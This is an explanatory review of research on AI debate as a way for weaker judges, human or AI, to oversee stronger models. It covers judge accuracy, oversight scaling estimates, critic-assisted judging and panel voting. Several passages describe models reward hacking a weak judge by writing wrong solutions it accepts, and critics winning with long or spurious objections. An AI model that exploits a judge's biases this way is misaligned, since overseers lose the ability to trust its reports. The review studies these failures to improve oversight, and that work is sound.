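Of the judges who started out wrong, 35% switched after a debate, compared with 11% of those who started out right. In consultancy, about 41% of those who were wrong switched, and so did 44% of those who were right. The consultant defended each answer equally often, so it should have contradicted about half of the judges in each group. If only the judges it contradicted switched, more than four in five of them did so, whether the consultant was right or wrong. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

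### How strong the result is

The rise from 38 to 53 correct judges is unlikely to be due to chance. If debate had no effect on accuracy, judges who switched would be equally likely to move to the correct answer or away from it, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 0.3% of the time. After adjusting for the number of tests they ran, Carro and colleagues report a probability of 2.8%.

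However, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, their accuracy would be at least this far from 50% about one time in six.

Both statements can be true because fewer than half of the judges were right before the debate. At that point, people with a true general belief chose the right specific claim 62% of the time, while those with a false belief chose it only 20% of the time. If all 92 had forgotten their beliefs and guessed, about 46 would have been right, 8 more than at the start. But the debates did more than make people doubt what they believed, because guessing would also have made about 19 of the 38 correct judges switch to the wrong answer, and only 4 did.

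The size of the improvement also depends on the mix of beliefs among the judges, which the researchers chose. After the debate, 70% of the judges with a true general belief were right, compared with only 44% of those with a false one, the group that most needs debate to correct it. If 80% of the judges had started with a true belief and each group's accuracy had changed as much as it did in the experiment, overall accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65%, an improvement of 12 points instead of 16.

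The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, about 9 points, is also weak evidence. Samples of this size would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time even if the two procedures were equally good. Debate's judges started with more wrong answers, which hides much of its apparent advantage. If half the judges in each group had started out right and then judges had switched at the rates in the table, about 62% would have been right after debate and 49% after consultancy. That comparison favours debate more clearly, but it depends on only 57 people who switched.

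Another 232 people judged debates on their own before discussing them with other people or AI systems. Before any discussion, debate raised the number of correct verdicts from 66 to 80 in one group of 127, and from 53 to 57 in another group of 105. With the original 92 judges included, correct verdicts rose from 157 of 324 (48%) to 190 (59%). The 95% interval around 59% runs from about 53% to 64%, which excludes chance. The most reasonable estimate is therefore that debate improved these judges' accuracy by about 10 points, less than the headline result. About four in ten were still wrong afterwards.

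Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about something the debate had not covered. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic flight, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had concluded that supersonic airliners existed could infer that it was probably a commercial flight. Of these judges, 58% were right, compared with 51% on a different claim beforehand. This is close to the accuracy of people asked about the question they had just seen debated, but again it is not clearly better than guessing. A larger version of this test would be valuable because judges have to draw an inference as well as remember which side sounded right.

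The ordinary questions required little reasoning of that kind. Carro and colleagues say their questions were difficult because the content was specialised, and did not require long chains of reasoning. The judges also had no verified quotations, so a person could reason carefully about both accounts of the 1970s and still not know which to believe.

The researchers wrote the claims from reliable sources, but no specialists checked them. For example, they counted as true the general belief that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might dispute. Mistakes in the answer key would tend to make judges look less accurate and the effect of debate look smaller.

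### What "weaker" means for the AI judges

The "weaker" AI models in the title of Carro and colleagues' paper were weaker than the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on general benchmarks, but not weaker than the human judges on these questions. They could usually answer correctly on their own, probably because the facts were in their training data. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not tell them to hold any particular belief.

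| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate while the people improved, but it was still right much more often at the end. GPT-5.2's improvement looks small next to the human one because it had few mistakes to correct. Its errors fell by 37%, from 30 to 19 in 198 debates, while the errors of the 92 people fell by 28%, from 54 to 39. By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much from debate as the people did. These two gains were the only statistically significant changes in the table.

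A judge who already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and can still be misled by a clever false argument. The human judges did not know the answers beforehand, so they had more to gain. The difference between people and AI models in this experiment may therefore reflect prior knowledge rather than skill at evaluating arguments.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the starting points more similar by instructing half the AI judges to hold a false belief. Starting accuracy then fell to about 50%. Debate raised it to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for GPT-4o, but changed it by less than two points for the other three models. This is still not a fair comparison with mistaken people. The instructions were to respond from an assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its answer may just have been following the first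 instruction.

The smallest models are a better example of weak judges, though not all of them started out less accurate than the humans. Gemma 3 4B was right 72% of the time before the debate and 48% afterwards. Evidently, it could answer some of the questions correctly on its own, and the debates led it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

### Detective stories and self-declared expertise

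Liu and colleagues studied differences between human judges more directly. They recruited 400 people online from 35 countries, and analysed 369 of them after excluding people who read implausibly fast or could not say what the story was about. Each person read one AI-written debate about a minor crime, such as the theft of a necklace, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The debaters had the full story and were told not to invent facts. The judges saw only the debate, so the gap between debaters and judges was again mainly one of information. Judges earned a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict.

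Before the task, people reported their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and puzzles. None of these predicted greater accuracy. People who said they were very familiar with detective puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they were unfamiliar with them. That difference is barely significant and was one of many comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. People who said they knew the rhetorical technique used in their debate were also no better than others at resisting it.

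This doesn't show that ability is irrelevant, because the judges as a group barely did better than guessing, with about 190 of the 369 verdicts right. Accuracy was no higher in the debates without slanted rhetoric, where 37 of 72 verdicts were right. If a debate doesn't give judges enough evidence to find the culprit, an expert will do no better than anyone else.

Accuracy also varied widely between stories. Among the people who explained their verdict, it was 72% for a story about a missing quarterback and 29% for one about a missing briefcase. For each story's wrong answer, Liu and colleagues had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty, so the debaters defending that answer sometimes had a case that seemed better than the true one.

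In such a story, good reasoning could lead people to the wrong suspect if the evidence in the debate points that way. Suppose that able judges are right 80% of the time on easy stories and 25% on misleading ones, while less able judges are right 65% and 40% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of story, both groups would average about 53%. An analysis that combined the stories would show no effect of ability, even though the groups' accuracy differed on both kinds.

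Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the order was fixed within each story. The honest side spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and second in the other two, which were harder. The same figures could therefore arise even if the order of speakers made no difference. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to reverse the order within each story.

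The judges' written reasons show in more detail how they differed. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), compared with 86 of 186 (46%) for everyone else. Most of this difference came from the necklace story, where one side pointed to heel marks and the other to a colonel's large pockets, in which he could have hidden the necklace. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time in this story, compared with 25% for the others. In the quarterback story, these judges did slightly worse than the others.

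These figures don't show whether looking for physical evidence is a useful skill, because people gave their reasons after choosing a suspect. Anyone who chose the real thief would naturally mention the heel marks, since they were the main evidence against that person. To test whether looking for physical evidence improves accuracy, an experimenter would have to tell some judges to do so before they read the debate.

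### When confidence is a useful sign

Liu and colleagues also found that judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. The whole group was right only about half the time, so this isn't clear evidence that confident judges were worse than the rest, but counting only the most confident verdicts would not have improved accuracy.

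In Carro and colleagues' experiments, confidence did predict accuracy. Among people who had judged a debate, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 60 people were that confident, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 64% and 86%. The plausible range for Liu and colleagues' most confident judges goes up to only about 59%, so the difference between the two studies is probably real.

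One explanation is that the judges had different reasons to feel confident. In Carro and colleagues' debates, someone who recognised a fact, such as the existence of Concorde, could be both confident and right. Liu and colleagues' judges couldn't recognise the facts of an invented burglary, so they had to go by how convincing each case seemed, and in some stories the case against the innocent suspect was more convincing. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't recognise any facts either, but they had verified quotations, which would usually fit the true answer better than the false one. Confidence is informative when the things that make judges feel sure are more common on the true side.

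If this is right, a measurement of how well judges' confidence predicts their accuracy on one set of questions may not hold for another. Confidence is most likely to mislead when a false case has been made to look strong, which is also when an organiser most needs a warning.

Carro and colleagues also compared judges by their confidence before the debate. Less confident judges improved by about 4 points more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers treat low confidence as a rough sign of a large gap between judge and debater. But it is a poor sign of a gap in reasoning ability, because a good reasoner who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules should also report low confidence.

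### No measure of the judges' reasoning

Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs and confidence but did not test their reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not test reasoning either, and relied on people's own descriptions of their expertise. Their study also asked about education but did not include it among the four measures it compared with accuracy. Michael and colleagues describe their judges by their experience of debate and argument, and Khan and colleagues selected theirs by agreement and explanations. These characteristics may be related to reasoning ability, but they cannot replace a test of it.

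Comparing the studies with one another doesn't fill the gap:

| Study | Judges | Evidence available to the judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly experienced debaters | Verified quotations from a story | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Paid annotators, after screening | Verified quotations from a story | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants | Debaters' claims about real technology | 58% |
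| Liu and colleagues | Online participants | Debaters' accounts of a fictional crime | 51% |

The experienced or screened judges did much better than the online participants, as we would expect if ability mattered a great deal. But they also had verified quotations, judged many debates each, and faced different questions. Any of these could account for a 30-point difference. We could separate these explanations only by giving similar people different kinds of evidence, or by giving different people the same debates.

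The online participants did not fully represent the public either. Liu and colleagues required a perfect approval rate on the recruitment platform and turned away people who twice failed to identify the purpose of the task. Carro and colleagues kept 507 of about 690 responses. They removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others to balance the beliefs in the sample. These exclusions were sensible ways to get usable data, but they probably removed many of the people who would find a written debate hardest to follow.

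A direct test would give the judges a reasoning test first and then have them all judge the same debates. Suppose each person judges only one debate, and the half with higher reasoning scores are right 65% of the time and the other half 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 370 people in each half, or roughly twice as many as Liu and colleagues had in total. Asking each person to judge several debates would reduce this number.

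To test the threshold model, the researchers would also need to know how accurate each group is without a debate. A debate that leaves a less able group at 55% accuracy has helped if the group would otherwise have scored 50%, but has hurt if it would have scored 60%. Asking judges for a verdict before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, would provide this information. A ten-minute reasoning test at the start would show whether the judges who switch to the right answer are the ones who reason best.

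## Experiments with AI judges of different strengths

None of the human studies tested the judges' reasoning and then gave everyone the same debates, but researchers have done something close to this with AI judges. A finished debate is a text, so an experimenter can give it to a weak model and a strong one and compare their verdicts. Each verdict costs little, and the model keeps no memory of earlier debates that could affect its verdict.

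### Weak models as stand-ins for less able people

These experiments tell us about people only if a weak model makes the kinds of mistakes that a less able person makes. There is some support for this. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that a model's accuracy as a judge roughly follows its general capability. And when Khan and colleagues had AI judges and people answer questions about stories they couldn't see, both did best with debate and worst alone:

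| Help available | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

However, the AI judges made different errors from the human judges. When Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and left the arguments unchanged, the AI judges often changed their verdicts, especially GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the weaker models. People judging debates showed little of this bias. A judge who always picks the first answer will be right half the time, however good the arguments are, so a weak model's low score may partly reflect this bias and not a failure to follow the debate. The AI judges also favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. They were overconfident, whereas the people were underconfident. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made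 people more accurate but did not help most of the AI judges.

Some of these comparisons probably exaggerate the difference, because Khan and colleagues screened their human judges, and less able people might judge more like the weak models. In the small study of arguments about compulsory voting and genetic engineering, students with low verbal ability also leaned towards whichever side they had read last. None of these studies compared the mistakes of weak models with those of less able people on the same debates, which researchers would have to do to settle the question.

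A weak model also usually has less knowledge than a strong one, as well as poorer reasoning, and it may be worse at keeping track of a long text. Kenton and colleagues suspect that current training favours answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be less familiar to these models than to a juror. AI judges are therefore more useful for finding out under which conditions debate helps than for predicting how accurate people will be.

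### Early results with hidden and visible evidence

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the 48% a judge got by guessing without the story.

AI judges of different strengths also read identical transcripts on 400 questions. Stronger judges were clearly more accurate with debate, but hardly more accurate with consultancy. This may be because the judges couldn't see the story, so a better reasoner could make more use of the key passage only if someone quoted it. The comparison doesn't measure how well judges question the consultant, which also matters in consultancy, because GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in every transcript. Some human judges would ask better questions than others.

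GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as before. Each extra round gives the judge more to keep track of and the dishonest side another chance to sound convincing. The difference between the two judges partly fits the threshold model.

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness, partly by changing how many drafts of each argument a debater could choose from. Judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. In consultancy, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

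In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested how far these results depended on the hidden story. They used nine collections of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged. Across the tasks, debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy with an assigned answer. The comparison with answering alone is more demanding:

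| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, when an article is hidden from the judge | The same comparison, when nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest. All the judges, including Gemma 7B, still did best when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped only GPT-3.5. That result is weak evidence because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, and the researchers compared several judges.

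The results in the last column do not fit a simple threshold. The weakest judge did worse with debate, as the threshold model predicts, but so did the strongest, probably for a different reason. Gemma 7B may have been unable to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them and could still be talked out of a correct answer. If people follow the same pattern, debate would most help judges of intermediate ability.

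Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only modestly in these experiments, and mostly on the questions with a hidden article. This makes sense if much of a debater's skill is choosing quotations. The result may be a poor guide to future systems, because developers had trained all these models to be honest, and the side defending the wrong answer may have argued worse than a model practised at lying would.

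Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the arguing model choose its own answer, as an ordinary assistant would. On the questions without a hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, or 71% when the question included an image. Without an opponent, judges tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, and weaker judges in particular lost accuracy overall. In an invented example, the model is right 84% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. With an opponent, these rates fall to 80% and 50%. The judge's overall accuracy drops from 79% to 75% because right answers are much more common, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong also drops, from 14% to 11%. Whether an opponent is worth adding depends on how much worse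 it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

### Elo ratings and the gap in ability

A chess player's Elo rating predicts how often they will beat an opponent. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the probability of winning is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

When D is 0, P is 1/2. When D is 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so P is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The weaker player, for whom D is −400, wins the other 9%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

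In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated a debate as a game between the judge and the debaters, which the judge wins by picking the correct answer. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, based on how often it won. They then compared these with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used the Chatbot Arena ratings as a rough measure of general ability.

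They expected ability to matter only within a certain range. Below some minimum, a player can't play the game, so a little more ability makes no difference. For example, a toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. Above some maximum, more ability doesn't help either, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. Between these limits, they assumed that skill at the game rises linearly with general ability.

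Models with higher general ratings were better judges of the debates, but their own debates were no harder to judge, presumably because the same model argued both sides and a stronger model improved both the false case and the true one. This pattern appeared on three of four collections of questions. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each collection, so exactly how much performance in each role changes with general rating is uncertain.

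If a stronger debater doesn't make the judge's task harder, the judge's own ability matters more than the gap in ability between judge and debater. This is encouraging for oversight, but the experiment didn't test judges without a debate, so it can't show whether the weakest judges would have done better alone.

Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate how well much weaker overseers would do. They allowed oversight to proceed in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate in the debate game falls as the gap in general ability grows, and levels off at about 50%; at a gap of 400 points, it is 51.7%.

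A judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time, so at 400 points debate would give the overseer almost no advantage. This 50% baseline also explains much of why debate has a much higher success rate than the other games in the study, which random players almost never win.

The estimate at 400 points is an extrapolation. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no judge in the experiment faced a debater more than 274 points above it. We also cannot convert these points into differences between people. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they like, so they reflect style and knowledge as well as reasoning, and nobody has rated human judges on the same scale.

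### When a critic helps a weaker judge

GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the models that Engels and colleagues tested are several generations old. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used newer debaters, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are no longer the strongest models either, because Anthropic has released several later versions of Opus and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra.

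The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge could see the whole problem. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison procedure, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

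An invented programming example shows what a critic can add. The task is to write a program that finds the largest product of any two numbers in a list, and the proposer's program multiplies the two largest numbers. The critic says that it fails on the list −9, −8, 2, 3. A judge who checks this sees that the program gives 2 × 3 = 6, while −9 × −8 = 72, and rejects the program. A judge who treats the criticism as testimony notes that the critic disagrees, but that the proposer gave a detailed explanation and seems more thorough.

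Most of the proposed programs were correct, so a judge who approved everything would score well on simple accuracy. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. If 74% of answers are correct, a judge who approves them all is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43 out of 1. The table shows how much debate changed macro-F1, in hundredths, and how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

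| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

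Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less when there was a critic.

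Judges' ability to solve the problems themselves did not predict which judges would benefit from the critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet it gained a lot from the critic. On the programming problems, though, the only judge that benefited was also the best solver of the three (65%, against 59% and 52%).

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic.

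The original prompt had told the judge to be sceptical and work through an example itself. Sometimes the weaker judge then invented a counterexample, made an arithmetic mistake in it, and rejected an answer that both debaters had correctly accepted. Changing the prompt had little effect on the stronger judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Telling a judge to reason independently may help only if it can do so reliably.

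Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. A second adviser who proposed and defended another answer was not an effective substitute for the critic, since this made no clear difference to one judge and made another significantly worse.

The clearest evidence about judge strength comes from a rerun in which Elasky and colleagues kept the programming debates the same and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, the same one that was debating:

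| What the judge saw | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A full debate | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic, but the two were almost equal with one. Debate's lead over the proposer's defence was therefore 14.0 points with the weaker judge and 3.3 with the stronger. In the forty-step example, debate widened the difference between two judges because each had to judge the last step themselves. In these experiments, both judges could adopt the critic's assessment, and in the pairings where debate helped, judges' scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

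The result also differs from Khan and colleagues' finding that judge strength mattered more in debate than in consultancy. The most likely reason is that the programming judge had everything it needed to check an answer, so a stronger judge could find more mistakes without help. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study depended on someone else to show them the story.

### What the two conditions would mean for people

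A less able person meets the first condition more easily, because almost any competent critic will be better than they are at spotting mistakes, but the second condition is harder for them. Someone who has trouble with negative numbers can't use the critic's list to test the program, and may have to judge by who sounds more thorough.

The two conditions therefore pull in opposite directions. Imagine a critic who is right 90% of the time, and three people who are right 50%, 65% and 85% of the time on their own. They successfully check the critic's claim in 10%, 60% and 95% of cases, and otherwise keep their own opinion. If checking makes them as accurate as the critic, they end up at about 54%, 80% and 90%. The person in the middle gains 15 points, and the other two gain 4 or 5. (These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles the one that Kenton and colleagues found when nothing was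 hidden from the judge.)

An able person who is tired or in a hurry may summarise two positions and choose one, much as gpt-oss-20B did. An experimenter could separate effort from skill by asking some judges to work through the critic's example before giving a verdict. The problem would have been effort if the less able judges then improved as much as the others, and skill if they made mistakes in the example.

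Elasky and colleagues let the critic give its own conclusion, even if it agreed with the proposer, so a judge who simply trusted a competent critic would usually do well. If the critic's goal were to make the judge reject a correct answer, trusting it would be dangerous and checking its claims would matter more.

### Training models against a weak judge

Critics of that kind can emerge when developers reward a model for winning debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the verdicts of a weaker, fixed AI judge to train a model to solve mathematical problems. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given, here by writing wrong solutions that the judge accepts.

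Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its solutions eventually got worse. The judge's verdicts became less reliable as the model learned what the judge would accept. The researchers then trained the model to play both solver and critic, with each role earning reward at the other's expense, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems with this form of debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. Debate's small advantage at the peak matters less than the fact that performance held up afterwards, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

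The model learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, but adding a rebuttal by the solver made up for this. Rebuttals did little for the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, and extra rounds harmed Khan and colleagues' weakest judge. Training may explain the difference, because rewarding a critic for winning encourages it to invent objections, which the solver needs a chance to answer.

Debate did not automatically protect the judge. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real mistake clearly. They also tried using the correct answers to train the critic, rewarding it when it brought the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned slowly, and they suspect this was because the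 judge was too inconsistent and too resistant to changing its verdict. A weak judge can therefore reject good criticism as well as accept bad criticism.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, training with a weaker judge improved the model's mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this got worse as training continued. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used problems their model could already mostly solve, and so had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason.

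*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats debate as a way for a model to learn from a sequence of verdicts, and shows theoretically that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns.

The gap in ability was small in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment. The judge could solve about 67% of the new problems itself, compared with 75% for the trained model at its best. The judge also could not learn from experience. A person who had read a hundred long, empty objections might start to distrust them, but might also get tired and stop reading.

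## Selecting, training and combining judges

The AI judge in that training experiment stayed the same throughout. Organisers who use human judges can choose the better ones, train them, assign several to the same debate, or have a computer do part of the checking.

### Choosing judges

None of the debate experiments gave judges a reasoning test, so we can only estimate the benefit of screening people with one. Suppose applicants' accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and test scores correlate 0.4 with accuracy, about as strongly as scientific reasoning correlated with ratings of fallacies in the Finnish study. Hiring the top-scoring fifth of applicants would then raise average accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

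The organiser could instead try applicants out on debates with known answers. On the same assumptions, six trial debates would predict a judge's accuracy about as well as the test. Twenty would give a correlation of about 0.62 and a gain of about 7 points. But twenty debates take far longer than a short test, and the organiser would have to pay five applicants for each one hired. The trial also assumes that people who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on questions without them, where a debater may be better at misleading them.

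Forecasting provides some evidence that past results are a good basis for selection. In the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011, thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that people's accuracy in one year correlated about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. Roughly 70% of the top 2% stayed in the top group the following year, although the project had also put them in teams together, which probably helped. These forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80% of the public, but scores that high are too common for a test alone to have picked them out.

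Forecasters and debate judges both weigh incomplete evidence, but debaters can tailor their arguments to mislead a particular judge, a problem forecasters don't face. Forecasters also eventually learn whether they were right, which a judge may never do when nobody can check the answer.

Screening judges partly for agreement, as Khan and colleagues did, requires no known answers, but it can also select people who share a misconception.

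### Training judges

Training has produced modest gains in forecasting. Tetlock and Gardner describe a tutorial that took about an hour to read and covered basics such as starting from how often similar events happen. It improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the whole year. However, much of the advice concerns estimating probabilities and would not help a judge find a missing premise.

Teaching people to evaluate arguments takes longer. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Philip Abrami and colleagues, 2015) combined several hundred results and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (Simon Cullen and colleagues, 2018) studied a university seminar where students practised diagramming arguments from philosophical texts.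 These students improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from law school admission tests. The researchers did not assign students at random, so greater motivation may explain part of the difference.

A trained debater can adapt to the judges, whereas standard tests of critical thinking don't adapt to the person taking them. If a course teaches judges to distrust long objections, a debater rewarded for winning will learn to write short ones. Organisers would therefore have to keep testing judges against the debaters' current tactics and keep paying for the training.

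### Whom a selected panel represents

Selecting judges by ability also changes who decides. One earlier question was whether four extra months of life are worth a cancer drug's severe side effects. Judges who reason well are better at checking the four-month figure, but not at deciding whether the months are worth it. If 60% of patients would refuse the drug and only 30% of a younger, healthier panel would, the panel will vote for a drug that most patients would refuse.

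The philosopher David Estlund raises a related problem in *Democratic Authority* (2008), which he calls the demographic objection. People with more education may reason better on average but also share biases that come with their background, and these biases could outweigh the benefit. The objection applies to questions of fact as well as value. It is hard to dismiss because the people best placed to notice a shared bias may be the ones left out when judges are selected.

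One compromise is to have selected judges decide the facts and a representative panel decide what matters. This works for the cancer drug because the two questions are easy to separate. It is harder when one word involves both questions, as in a debate about whether a drug is "safe". Screening for agreement would be especially bad for the panel because it would remove people whose values differ from the majority's.

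### The Condorcet jury theorem

Combining several judges can make up for some of their individual weakness. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the conditions in 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of judges vote between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

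where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. According to the theorem, if p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If p is below one half, P(n) falls towards 0.

When each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 3 judges is right 65% of the time, a vote of 11 about 75%, and a vote of 101 about 98%. When each judge is right 40% of the time, those panels are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time. Larger panels are therefore more likely to be wrong on questions that mislead most judges. Of Liu and colleagues' judges who explained their verdicts, 29% solved the story about the missing briefcase. A majority vote of 11 such judges would be right about 7% of the time.

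The simple version also assumes that all the judges are equally accurate. Imagine a panel with one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time. If the best judge is right, the majority is right when at least two of the other four are, which has a probability of 0.821. If the best judge is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which has a probability of 0.475. The majority's accuracy is therefore

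0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 ≈ 0.79.

The organiser would do better to send the other four home.

Weighted voting avoids this loss. The best weight for each independent judge is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* uses the same quantity to measure confidence. With natural logarithms, the best judge has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has 0.41. The other four have a combined weight of 1.62, so they can't outvote the best judge even when they all disagree with that judge. In that case, the odds are 9 to 1.5⁴, or about 9 to 5.1, in favor of the best judge's answer, which gives it a 64% chance of being right. Six unanimous judges of the weaker kind would overrule the best one.

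Organisers have to estimate these weights, and estimates from a short trial can be wrong. A judge whose true accuracy is 60% has about a 5% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 trial debates right. With four such judges, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will score at least 80% in the trial.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

Independence among judges is harder to achieve than accuracy above one half. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time, but one question in ten is so misleading that they all get it wrong. On the other questions, each is right 89% of the time, independently. The majority will be right on 89% of all questions, compared with 94% if all the errors were independent. Adding a hundred more judges of the same kind would raise this only to 90%, because they would get the same misleading questions wrong.

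Weighted voting doesn't solve this problem, because the weights above assume that the judges' errors are independent. If five judges all relied on one misleading article, the formula counts the article five times.

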